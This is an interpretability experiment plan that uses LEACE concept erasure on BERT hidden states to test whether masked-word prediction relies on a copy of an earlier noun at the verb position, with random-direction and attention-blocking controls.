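1. Generate many sentences like "my dog is hairy", combining 30 nouns equally often with the same verbs and openings. The other visible words then reveal nothing about the noun.
2. Mask the last word, run BERT, and collect the hidden states at the verb after one layer.
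3. Fit LEACE on these states, with the noun as the label. Check on new sentences that a freshly trained probe falls to chance, about 3.3%.
4. Apply the removal at the verb, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the probability of the original last word falls.
5. Compare this with the removal of equally many random directions that hold the same amount of variation.

If the probability falls more than in the control, that would show that BERT's prediction depends on the copy at the verb. If it hardly changes, BERT may have taken "dog" directly from the position of "dog". To test this, one could prevent the masked position from attending to "dog" in the remaining layers, with and without the removal. If the removal lowers the probability only when this attention is blocked, the copy works as a backup. The experiment would also have to account for copies at other positions, such as that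 of "my", and repeat the removal at every later layer, because attention could bring "dog" back to the verb.

In natural text, removing "San" from the vector at "Francisco" would also remove part of what identifies "Francisco" itself. One remedy is to subtract the average hidden state for the current token from each hidden state, then fit the removal on what remains. The removal would then target only the differences between occurrences of the same token, such as "dog" after "my" and "dog" after "the".
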